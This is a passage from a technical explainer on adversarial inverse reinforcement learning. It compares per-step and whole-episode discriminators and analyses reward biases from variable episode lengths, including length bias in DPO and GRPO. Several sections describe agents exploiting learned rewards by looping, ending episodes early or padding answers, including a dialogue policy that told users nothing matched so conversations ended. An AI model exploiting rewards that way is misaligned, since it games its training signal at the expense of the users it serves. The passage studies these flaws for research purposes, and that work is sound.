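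Take the earlier demonstration of 1,000 steps, in which 100 steps each add 0.1 to the logit and the other 900 add nothing. The trajectory-level loss gives every step a weight of 0.00005, while the per-step loss gives 0.475 to the 100 steps and 0.5 to the other 900, about 10,000 times as much. The contrast is sharper if a single step adds 10 to the logit and the rest add nothing. The trajectory-level loss still gives every step a weight of 0.00005, because that one step is enough to identify the whole episode. The per-step loss gives that weight only to the one step and 0.5 to the other 999.

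This is only a limited form of credit assignment. A pair's weight depends on how easily the classifier recognises it, which may have little to do with how much the action contributed to success. Every pair in a demonstration gets the same label, whether or not the action was useful. If people always pause before they pour, the pause distinguishes them from the robot, and AIRL will reward it.

The per-step loss also does not remove saturation entirely. It stops small differences from adding up over an episode, but a cue visible at every step, such as a human hand guiding the robot's arm, still makes every pair easy to classify.

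### How many examples an episode is worth

Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each give a trajectory-level classifier 50 positive examples and a pair classifier 50,000. The number of negative examples, which come from the policy, increases by the same factor. Fu and colleagues collected 10,000 steps per policy update on their larger tasks. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, that would give a trajectory-level classifier only ten negative examples per update and a pair classifier 10,000.

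The real gain is much smaller than a factor of 1,000, because consecutive pairs are nearly copies of each other. A robot's arm, for example, is almost where it was one step ago. Suppose some feature of the state has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, and the correlation falls off geometrically with distance. An episode of 1,000 steps then determines the feature's average about as precisely as 53 independent steps would. With a correlation of 0.99, the episode is worth fewer than six independent steps. Anything that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the position of the cup, provides only one example per episode.

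Common practice in imitation research is consistent with this. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues gave each algorithm 11 demonstrations and kept only every 20th pair, which leaves 550 pairs for episodes of 1,000 steps. They thinned the data to make the tasks harder, but the best configurations still achieved excellent results on the easier tasks. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, such thinning discards 95% of the pairs but only about a quarter of the information.

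### The first benchmark

Fu and colleagues ran the first experiments with GAN-GCL and compared it with AIRL and GAIL on four simulated control tasks. Each algorithm received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

| Method | Judges | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
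| GAIL | single pairs | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | single pairs | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Demonstrator | – | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

GAN-GCL learned practically nothing on Swimmer, where it scored about the same as a random policy (−11.5). On Ant, it closed about a third of the gap between a random policy (−108.1) and the demonstrator, while AIRL closed 82% and GAIL 89%. Fu and colleagues conclude that a discriminator trained on trajectories "easily overfits" and gives the policy a poor signal.

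The methods also differed in ways other than the size of the unit they scored. AIRL's discriminator combined a linear reward term with a small neural network, whereas GAIL and GAN-GCL used a plain network with 32 units per layer. AIRL and GAN-GCL also trained their discriminators on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds, and both have the π term that GAIL lacks.

None of these differences alone can explain the failure, because a method that worked shares each one. GAIL succeeded with the same kind of network as GAN-GCL, and AIRL succeeded with the π term and the old samples. The differences could still matter in combination. If the discriminator evaluated old episodes with the current policy's probabilities, small mismatches would multiply over an episode but stay small for a single pair.

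All three methods also had the same number of environment steps, which gives a trajectory classifier far fewer examples than a classifier of single state-action pairs. GAN-GCL failed with that many steps, but the result doesn't show how it would do with more. The failure is still fair evidence that the problems derived from the formulas occur in practice.

### Whole episodes, windows and single transitions

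A later method allows a closer comparison, because one formula covers every length. Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, replace the learned reward in the discriminator with a learnable policy. Their discriminator is

D(τ) = P̃(τ) / (P̃(τ) + P(τ)),

where P̃(τ) is the product of the learnable policy's action probabilities along the trajectory, and P(τ) is the same product for the policy that generated the latest episodes. The environment's own probabilities cancel. Training D to recognise demonstrations pushes the learnable policy towards the demonstrator's. The algorithm then uses that policy to generate the next episodes, so it needs no separate reinforcement learning step.

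The method, ASAF, can score an entire trajectory, a window of fixed length (ASAF-w) or a single transition (ASAF-1). Cutting an episode into pieces introduces an error, because the formula for a piece is right only if the learner and the demonstrator are equally likely to reach the state where the piece begins, which is false until the learner matches the demonstrator. For single transitions, this condition has to hold at every step.

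| Tasks | Demonstrations | How the three versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control and simple physics games | 10 | All three quickly matched the demonstrator |
| MuJoCo robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps | 25 | Windows and single transitions clearly beat whole trajectories |
| Pommerman, a bomb-laying board game | 150 | All three beat GAIL and AIRL |

The theoretical error therefore did little visible harm, and shorter pieces helped where episodes were long. On the MuJoCo tasks, though, the whole-trajectory version waited for 25 episodes before each update, while the others updated every 2,000 steps. On Half-Cheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the shorter pieces allowed more than twelve times as many updates from the same experience. Barde and colleagues themselves blame the need to collect several episodes per update. Their search for the best window considered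 lengths from 100 to 1,000 steps and settled on 200 for three of the robots and 100 for the fourth, which suggests that a piece need not be a single step to be short enough. (The search used only two runs per setting.)

Whole trajectories did much better here than in the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, and the formula may explain why. Each round of ASAF starts with the two policies equal, so D is exactly 1/2 on every trajectory, however long, even if the discriminator was saturated at the end of the last round. In GAN-GCL, f carries over from round to round, so the logit starts wherever the last round left it. ASAF also has no Z to estimate, because products of action probabilities are already normalised.

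The same paper proves what AIRL's plain discriminator learns before the policy has caught up with the demonstrator. The best f is then

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)),

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and d_E(s) and d_π(s) are how often the demonstrator and the learner visit the state. In the corridor, the demonstrator reaches cell 2 after one step 65% of the time and the coin-tossing agent 50% of the time. The score for moving right from there is −0.31 + 0.26 = −0.05, where the soft advantage is −0.31. The extra 0.26 vanishes when the visits match.

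Barde and colleagues turned this result into another single-transition method, which accounts for the state visits correctly. It performed well on small tasks but failed on harder ones, where the cruder ASAF-1 still worked. They argue that the correct version failed because it needs examples of several different actions in a state to normalise their scores, and these are hard to get when an observation contains 960 numbers, as in Pommerman, rather than two to eight, as in the small tasks.

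### Turning the classifier's output into a reward

Once a discriminator judges single pairs, someone still has to choose how its output becomes a reward. AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), and GAIL's original version uses −log(1 − D). Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat this as a separate stage. The classifier first estimates ℓ, the logarithm of how much more often the demonstrator visits a pair than the policy does. A fixed function then converts ℓ into a reward. The functions below agree about which classifier is best, yet they give the policy very different incentives:

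| Reward function | ℓ = −2 (the policy visits more) | ℓ = 0 (equal visits) | ℓ = 2 (the demonstrator visits more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL: ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| log D | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| FAIRL: −ℓ exp(ℓ) | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| DAIL: ½ · D · (tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Orsini and colleagues compared the first four on ten tasks, in a study that varied over 50 design choices and trained more than 500,000 agents. FAIRL did worst, probably because its exponential term can become very large. AIRL's reward did best with demonstrations from a trained program, but GAIL's did best with demonstrations from people. Most benchmarks, including that of Fu and colleagues, use only artificial demonstrations, so their rankings may not carry over to human ones.

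The study also tested AIRL's method of inserting the policy's probabilities into the discriminator. This clearly hurt performance, mainly in combination with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. An ordinary classifier did as well or better. That finding concerns only imitation, and Orsini and colleagues note that AIRL's additions had another purpose, which was to recover a reward that transfers. Pair classifiers could also overfit. On the harder tasks they needed explicit regularisation, meaning a penalty or other restriction that keeps the classifier from becoming too accurate, though standard methods such as dropout often worked as well as specialised ones.

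DAIL, in the last row, came from an automated search. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose new functions by combining existing ones, trained a policy with each, and kept the functions whose policies behaved most like the demonstrator. The search tried 200 candidates in three hours on one small video game. On that game, DAIL scored 12.5% higher than GAIL, the best of the older functions. It also beat all the older functions on other games from the same collection. On simulated robots it led on most measures, although AIRL's median was slightly higher. DAIL beat GAIL in only three of the five settings the researchers tried for regularising the discriminator.

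Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to DAIL's bounded values and to its near-zero reward for pairs typical of random behaviour, for which GAIL still gives some reward. However, DAIL loses the link to a maximum entropy reward. With AIRL's function, the rewards of an episode add up to a return plus an entropy bonus, and f can be separated from the rest. The rewards from a squashed version of ℓ do not add up this way, and the researchers acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantees. A function that trains a policy well may therefore be useless for inferring what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

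*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) puts more emphasis on making the reward interpretable. Its discriminator for language models takes only a list of named properties of a response as input, so people can inspect what it rewards. The method refits the discriminator as the policy changes, but a policy can still over-optimise this kind of reward.

### A case where one score per episode wins

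A language model writes out a solution token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so the solution is a trajectory, and a discriminator can judge it as a whole, step by step or token by token. *AIRL-S* (2025) applies the AIRL discriminator to single reasoning steps. The state is the question plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. The method uses solutions that reached the right answer as demonstrations, so it learns a reward for each step without anyone labelling steps.

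Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared three levels of detail directly. Their classifier gave a score at the last token only, at every 15th token or at every token, and the reward was again log D − log(1 − D). These are the percentages of school arithmetic problems that three models solved after training:

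| Model | One score per solution | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

Across these and two other sets of questions, giving one score per solution worked best in seven of nine cases. Its advantage was often small. On medical questions, the three options were within 2.5 points of each other for every model, which is close to the margin of error. But the one collapse, to 38.4%, happened when every token was scored. Fanconi and colleagues say that per-token training amplifies the classifier's mistakes and makes the reward noisier.

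This contradicts the benchmark by Fu and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the two whole-episode classifiers work differently. GAN-GCL's logit is a sum of per-step terms that grows with the horizon, whereas the language-model classifier reads the entire solution and returns one number. A judgement of a whole episode can therefore be stable if it isn't computed as such a sum.

Fanconi and colleagues also label solutions differently, counting a solution as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's, even if the learner wrote it, and as negative otherwise. They add expert solutions with inserted errors to the negatives. These labels keep the classifier from relying on writing style, but when it scores every token, the correct steps before a mistake are also labeled negative. Giving the whole solution a single score at the end avoids this problem.

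The detailed scores also had little chance to help the policy. The training algorithm averaged them over each solution and gave every token the same credit, which discarded any information about which tokens mattered.

The per-token scores did contain information about where a solution went wrong. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the per-token score. The drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, against about 12% by chance. With a score at every 15th token, the drop was in the right place in up to 86% of cases, against 56% by chance.

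## Episodes of different lengths

In the corridor and ring examples, every episode had the same number of steps. Real episodes usually end when something happens, such as a robot falling over, a customer hanging up or a language model finishing its answer. Unequal lengths distort the probability of a whole trajectory. They also make the sign of a per-step reward matter, because an agent that can end an episode can choose how many rewards to collect.

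### Why one Z does not fit every length

Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability at every step. A 5-step episode then has a log-probability of 5 × log(1/4), or about −6.9, and a 50-step episode has one of about −69.3. The trajectory discriminator of Finn and colleagues has the logit f(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), so before f has learned anything, the last term adds 6.9 for the short episode and 69.3 for the long one. No single value of log Z can offset both. If log Z is 6.9, the discriminator gives short episodes a probability of about 1/2 of being demonstrations, but gives long ones a probability of almost 1. If log Z is 69.3, the probability is about 1/2 for long episodes and almost 0 for short ones.

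The learned return can close the gap by subtracting log 4, or about 1.39, for each step. The maximum entropy model needs the same penalty, because with a reward of zero all trajectories are equally likely. There are 1,024 possible sequences of 5 actions and about 10³⁰ of 50, so almost all the probability goes to long episodes. If half of the demonstrations are short, fitting the model produces a penalty of about 1.39 per step, even if the demonstrator is indifferent to length. When all episodes have the same length, Z absorbs any such constant.

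With continuous actions, the two probabilities are densities with different units. If each action is a distance in metres, the density of a 5-step episode has units of 1/metre⁵ and that of a 50-step episode has units of 1/metre⁵⁰. Switching to centimetres lowers the log-density by 4.6 per step, which is 23 for the short episode and 230 for the long one. The gap between them therefore changes by 207, even though the robot's movements are the same.

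One remedy is to pad short episodes with imaginary steps. After its real end, a short episode enters an absorbing state and stays there until it is as long as the others. Padding corrects the log-probabilities only if the imaginary steps also involve a choice of action. If the absorbing state has a single action, that action has probability 1 and adds nothing to the log-probability, so the short episode stays at −6.9. If it has four equally likely actions, every padded episode has a log-probability of −69.3, and the same Z works for all of them.

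The number of actions in the absorbing state determines what behaviour a reward of zero produces. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) compares the maximum entropy model with relative entropy IRL, a related method that keeps behaviour close to a chosen baseline policy. If the baseline acts at random, the two agree as long as all trajectories have the same length. When lengths differ, a reward of zero produces random behaviour in relative entropy IRL but a strong preference for long episodes in the maximum entropy model.

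According to Snoswell and colleagues, earlier maximum entropy algorithms accepted only demonstrations of equal length. Their algorithm computes the partition function Z exactly for demonstrations of mixed lengths. A basic version takes time proportional to the square of the longest demonstration's length, and padding reduces this to linear time. The algorithm needs known dynamics and a finite set of states, so it doesn't help a robot that has to learn from samples.

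### Booking a hotel by dialogue

Task-oriented dialogues, in which a system helps a user with a task such as booking a hotel or finding a train, vary in length because each ends when the user is satisfied or gives up. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, learned a reward for such a system from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations between people that average about seven turns. They first derived a maximum entropy loss for whole conversations, then replaced it with one for state-action pairs, arguing that rewards for whole conversations are sparse and that estimates of them may have high variance because conversations differ in length.

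Their method, GDPL, raises the average score of pairs from human conversations and lowers the average score of pairs from the system's own. They tested it with a simulated user:

| System | Reward | Turns per conversation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPL | learned, given at every turn | 7.6 | 86.5% |
| GDPL with AIRL's discriminator | learned, given at every turn | 7.9 | 80.5% |
| GDPL-sess | learned for each turn, but given as one sum at the end | 7.5 | 76.4% |
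| ALDM | from a classifier of whole conversations, given at the end | 12.5 | 61.2% |
| PPO | written by hand | 9.8 | 59.1% |

GDPL and GDPL-sess differ only in the timing of the reward, so theirs is the cleanest comparison, and the 10-point gap between them supports the argument about sparsity. ALDM judges whole conversations but also uses a different kind of network, so its larger gap has several possible causes. None of the experiments varied episode length while keeping everything else fixed, so the argument about variance is plausible but untested.

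Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, studied a simulated car that changes lanes, in episodes that end with a crash, a completed lane change or a timeout. They also chose single pairs to avoid high variance, citing the results of Fu and colleagues rather than a comparison of their own.

Pooling pairs also gives longer episodes more weight. A conversation of 20 turns supplies four times as many pairs as one of 5 turns, so it has four times the influence on the learned reward. If people need longer conversations for difficult requests, those requests will make up a disproportionate share of the training data.

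### Rewards that prolong or shorten an episode

Reinforcement learning code stops adding up rewards when an episode ends, which amounts to giving every later step a reward of zero. A person who writes a reward by hand can take that into account, but in a learned reward, where zero falls is often an accident of the formula. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can bias the agent. If the learned reward is always positive, the agent gains by prolonging the episode (survival bias), and if it is always negative, the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as it can (termination bias).

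*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this problem with three states and a limit of ten steps. From the first state, the agent always moves to the second. From there it can go back or move to a third state, which ends the episode, so the quickest exit takes two steps. In EarlyTerm+, every step gives a reward of 1, so the agent earns 2 by leaving at once and 10 by staying until the limit. In EarlyTerm−, every step gives a reward of −1, so the totals are −2 and −10. A good agent should therefore stay until the limit in EarlyTerm+ and leave at once in EarlyTerm−.

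Suppose that the discriminator has learned nothing and returns 0.5 for every pair. The three common reward functions then give these returns in both tasks:

| Reward function | Reward per step | Leave after 2 steps | Stay for 10 steps | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 6.93 | stay |
| log D | −0.69 | −1.39 | −6.93 | leave |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no preference |

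The first function solves EarlyTerm+ and the second solves EarlyTerm−, without any information from the demonstrations. Freire and colleagues observed this pattern in published implementations of a single algorithm, GAIL. Two matched the demonstrator in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, while a third did the opposite.

Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns a reward from comparisons of clips, gave expert results in some runs and random ones in others. The implementation compared clips of equal length, and in these tasks all such clips have the same true return, so the comparisons contained no information. The learned reward kept its random initial values, and their sign decided the outcome. Equal-length clips cause a similar problem in other tasks. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the predicted preference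 unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant. The constant does not matter when episodes have a fixed length, but it can determine what the agent does when the agent can end an episode.

### Why a trained discriminator can still reward loops

Training the discriminator does not always remove the bias. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, a demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the pairs in both, so the best discriminator returns 1/2 for it. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's pairs and a quarter of the agent's, which gives 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstrations. The ideal output for it is 0, but a real classifier might return 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

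| Reward function | Straight to the goal | With one loop |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| log D | −1.09 | −6.33 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.69 | −3.88 |

Because D lies between 0 and 1, −log(1 − D) is never negative. The backward move therefore receives a reward of zero at worst, and the agent then earns another reward for repeating the correct move. The function log D gives the backward move a large negative reward, but it also gives correct moves a negative reward. AIRL uses the sum of the two functions, which is positive where D is above 1/2 and negative where it is below, so it can reward one move and punish another.

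Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate how strong the incentive to loop can be. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each of the demonstrator's actions and zero for any other action. An agent one step from the goal gets R for finishing. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, its discounted return is γR / (1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the return is almost 50R. If each wrong action instead has a reward of −R, the same loop has a return of about −R/2, so finishing is better.

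Loops also appear in dialogue. In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) removed the part of GDPL's loss that lowers the scores of the system's own pairs. The learned reward was then high and positive for all human-like pairs, and nothing discouraged repetition. They illustrate such a loop with a user who keeps asking for details of a restaurant and a system that keeps suggesting that the user try it. Looping conversations became more common during training and the average conversation grew longer. With the full GDPL loss, loops became less common and conversations grew shorter.

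They then tried a simpler design, which learns a reward only from human conversations and adds a penalty of 30,000 for any repeated state-action pair. This system succeeded more often than GDPL, whose results worsened after the tenth round of training. GDPL had begun to tell users that nothing matched their request, a message that makes the simulated user end the conversation at once. Shimoyama and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, a failure of adversarial training in which a policy settles on a few actions. The penalty works because a helpful conversation rarely needs to return to exactly the same situation. The same rule would not suit a walking robot, which has to repeat its movements.

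A reward whose bias happens to suit the task can make it look as if imitation has succeeded. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with the reward −log(1 − D) and a discriminator fixed at 0.5, which gives the same positive reward at every step. The resulting policy used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the demonstrator's reward and did better than a policy trained to copy the demonstrator directly.

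### Giving the ended state a reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DAC, replaces the implicit zero reward with a learned one. After the last real step, it adds a transition into an absorbing state, marked by a flag in the state description. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so the agent receives a high reward for ending an episode if the demonstrator's episodes also end, and a low reward if they don't.

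The early-termination tasks show how this changes the incentives. Suppose that half of the agent's episodes leave after two steps and half stay for all ten, and pad every episode to ten steps. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the discriminator sees only whether the episode has ended. In EarlyTerm−, the demonstrator leaves at once, so 80% of its padded steps are in the absorbing state, against 40% of the agent's. In EarlyTerm+, none of the demonstrator's steps are. With the reward −log(1 − D), the returns are:

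| Task | Reward per step before the end | Reward per step after the end | Leave after 2 steps | Stay for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyTerm− | 0.29 | 1.10 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| EarlyTerm+ | 0.98 | 0 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The agent now makes the right choice in both tasks, although the reward function still can't be negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the change on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another, using demonstrations people gave in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the arm failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

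In the much larger study by Orsini and colleagues, five of the ten tasks had episodes of varying length, and longer episodes were better. On those tasks, −log(1 − D) performed far better than the other reward functions until the researchers added an absorbing state, which removed its advantage. They conclude that the bias, more than imitation, had driven much of the learning. They also note that the theory linking these reward functions to matching state-action marginals assumes episodes of equal length.

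The standard form of AIRL cannot learn a reward for the absorbing state. Gleave and Toyer point out that its loss covers only the steps before the episode ends, so the discriminator is never trained on the absorbing state. Adding the absorbing-state steps requires changing the environment or the code around it, which Jena and colleagues consider a drawback because some environments can't be modified.

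They also found that a single absorbing state does not distinguish between good and bad endings. Their five grid tasks include several in which an episode can end in failure. The success rates come from 60 test episodes each:

| Task | The episode ends when the agent | −log(1 − D) | log D | Absorbing-state reward | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | reaches the goal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
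| DoorKey | reaches a goal behind a locked door | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | opens any of four doors (only the red one counts) | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | opens the blue door (it should open the red one first) | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | reaches the goal or touches lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With the absorbing-state reward, the agent opened the red door about as often as if it had picked one of the four at random. The discriminator can still give a low score to the step that opens the wrong door, but that is only one step. With γ = 0.99, staying in the absorbing state for ever is worth 99 times its reward per step, and the agent collects that whichever door it opens. (The researchers wrote their own version of DAC with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.)

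### Rewards of either sign

In these tests, the reward function that can take positive and negative values did best or tied for best on every task, and it needs no change to the environment. But in all five tasks the agent has to reach a goal, so the results provide little evidence about tasks such as walking, where the agent has to keep the episode going.

Kostrikov and colleagues expect problems with AIRL early in training. The discriminator then easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so D is below 1/2 and the reward is negative on most pairs the agent visits. The agent may learn to fall over quickly before it has learned to walk, so they recommend a learned absorbing-state reward for AIRL as well.

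Training a new agent on AIRL's learned score, f, can bring the bias back. After ideal training, f is the log-probability of the demonstrator's action, which is never positive when the actions are discrete. During AIRL training, the term −log π offsets this negative reward, and the two cancel on average once the agent matches the demonstrator. A new agent trained on f alone receives the negative reward at every step until the episode ends, so it has a reason to stop early that the demonstrator may never have had.

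### Testing with a fixed horizon

Even a method without a bias can benefit from the rule that ends an episode. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, gives the examples of CartPole, which ends when a pole falls over, and MountainCar, which ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either of these popular test tasks by learning only the sign of the reward. An absorbing-state reward does not fix this, because it only lets every algorithm exploit the rule equally well.

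The library's developers recommend test environments whose episodes all have the same number of steps. By default, their code for AIRL, GAIL and clip comparisons stops with an error if lengths differ. Gleave and Toyer also recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing existing algorithms. Christiano and colleagues had already removed variable lengths in 2017, so that the agent would learn what to do only from human feedback.

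A fixed horizon slows training because the agent has to continue after the outcome is settled, such as when a robot is already lying on the floor. It also avoids the problem only during training, since a deployed robot or dialogue system will still face episodes that end. The imitation documentation allows exceptions where the ending reveals little about a difficult task. For example, ending an episode when a robot falls over gives it no information about how to solve a Rubik's cube.

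### Adding up or averaging over tokens

A language model chooses when to stop, so the length of an answer affects its reward in similar ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. It has no separate reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is a sum over tokens,

r = Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before the training began. DPO raises this sum for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

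A sum over tokens favours long answers if its terms are mostly positive and short answers if they are mostly negative. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a sum of plain log-probabilities falls with every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this can bias training towards short answers. Dividing each probability by the reference model's before taking the logarithm removes the automatic fall, but the terms can then be mostly positive, in which case the sum tends to rise with length. If the average term is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens scores 1 and an equally good one of 500 tokens scores 5.

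*LaSeR* (2025) shows such a rise in 32 solutions that a reasoning model wrote to one competition mathematics problem. The summed log-ratio grew with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tended to end with higher scores. Wrong solutions are generally longer than right ones, so the score is a poor guide to which solution is correct. One problem is a small sample, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a related pattern from earlier experiments by Park and colleagues. DPO's reward was only weakly related to length on the preference data but substantially related to it on answers from the trained model, so a check on the training data alone would miss much of the problem. A penalty on length made the answers shorter, yet length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the reward in 11 of 12 settings.

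The preference data can also favor longer answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, notes that people tend to prefer longer answers even when the quality is the same, and that DPO then teaches the model to be verbose. The common remedy is to divide the summed reward by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses this average because the gap between two summed rewards partly reflects length instead of quality.

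Averaging reward over an episode's length removes the length bias, but it also removes any real benefit or harm from continuing. In the early-termination task EarlyTerm−, leaving at once and staying for ten steps both average −1 per step, so an agent that maximises the average has no reason to leave. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tested length normalisation on a version of DPO that gives tokens different weights, and scores fell significantly on two benchmarks of answer quality. According to the paper, the model then maximises the average reward per token even when this lowers the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that averaging reduces the exploitation of length but can harm instruction-following, and that the plain sum remains more common in production.

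DPO also lacks a term for the partition function. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links this omission to likelihood displacement, in which probability moves away from the answers in the training data. It adds a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two answers near its original value. Because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with each token, as in the four-action example, the penalty uses length-normalised probabilities to remain stable.

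Averaging can create its own bias when the whole answer receives a single reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a question and gives each an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. It then divides this advantage evenly among the answer's tokens. A correct answer with an advantage of 1 gives each token 0.01 if it has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000, so training reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty per token of 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly per token.

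*RL in Name Only?* (2025) identifies this bias and tests it with a simpler training method. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. The paper attributes much of the growth in answer length to wrong answers becoming disproportionately long, although researchers often interpret this growth as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

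## What ties a per-step score to the likelihood of a trajectory

A classifier of single pairs is easier to train than a classifier of whole episodes, but the maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. The AIRL paper argues that its per-step training still maximises the likelihood under this model. A trajectory's log-probability splits exactly into one term per step. However, these terms are soft advantages, not rewards, and AIRL's scores are guaranteed to take that form only once training has succeeded.

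### The split that preserves the likelihood

In a deterministic task without discounting, the soft advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s),

where V is the soft value and s' is the next state. Now add the soft advantages along a trajectory. The soft value of every state in the middle appears twice, with a plus sign for the step that enters the state and a minus sign for the step that leaves it. These terms cancel, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only the two ends remain:

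A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(s_H, a_H) = R(τ) + V(end) − V(s₁).

After the last step there is no reward left to collect, so V(end) is 0. The soft value of the start is log Z. The sum is therefore R(τ) − log Z, the log-probability of the trajectory. The corridor with three cells confirms this:

| Trajectory | Soft advantage, step 1 | Soft advantage, step 2 | Sum | Return − log Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
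| right, right | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.74 | 1 − 1.74 | 0.475 |
| right, stay | −0.43 | −1.31 | −1.74 | 0 − 1.74 | 0.175 |
| stay, right | −1.05 | −0.69 | −1.74 | 0 − 1.74 | 0.175 |
| stay, stay | −1.05 | −0.69 | −1.74 | 0 − 1.74 | 0.175 |

Rewards can't replace the advantages here. If we turned each step's rewards into probabilities separately, both first moves would get 0.5 because they have zero reward, and the trajectory that reaches the goal would get 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37 instead of 0.475. The soft value corrects this by including the second step's reward in the first step's score.

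Other splits also have the right sum, such as subtracting all of log Z on the first step and using plain rewards afterwards. With that split, the exponentials of the two first-step scores are 0.175 each, so they do not add up to 1. The soft advantage is the only split whose exponentials add up to 1 in every state, which makes each score the log-probability of an action. Requiring this reproduces the backward calculation that defines the soft value.

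Different rewards can have the same soft advantages. For example, the shaped version of the corridor, with its extra half point, has exactly the advantages in the table. This ambiguity can cause problems only if the environment changes.

With discounting, the sum of the soft advantages is no longer a trajectory's log-probability. If γ = 0.9 and we multiply each of the corridor's soft advantages by γ^t, they still telescope to the discounted return minus the soft value of the start, but the exponentials of the four sums add up to about 1.06 rather than 1. Gleave and Toyer call this exponential a discounted likelihood and note that it isn't a normalised probability distribution, because it raises the probability of each later action to a power below 1.

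When the dynamics are random, the return minus the soft value of the start may equal the log-probability of the actions only on average. Suppose the only available action leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −1 otherwise. The agent has no choice, so the log-probability of its action is 0, and the soft value of the start is also 0. The return minus the soft value is 1 or −1 in each episode, but it averages 0. Gleave and Toyer use this averaging to extend the result to random environments. The extended result is exact for the demonstrator's true distribution and only approximate for a finite set of demonstrations.

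### Why AIRL ends at the soft advantage

With AIRL's discriminator, exp f / (exp f + π), the argument that f becomes the soft advantage has four steps:

1. Adversarial training has its optimum where the policy matches the demonstrator, so π = π_E.
2. The two sources of pairs are then identical, and the best discriminator returns 1/2 for every pair.
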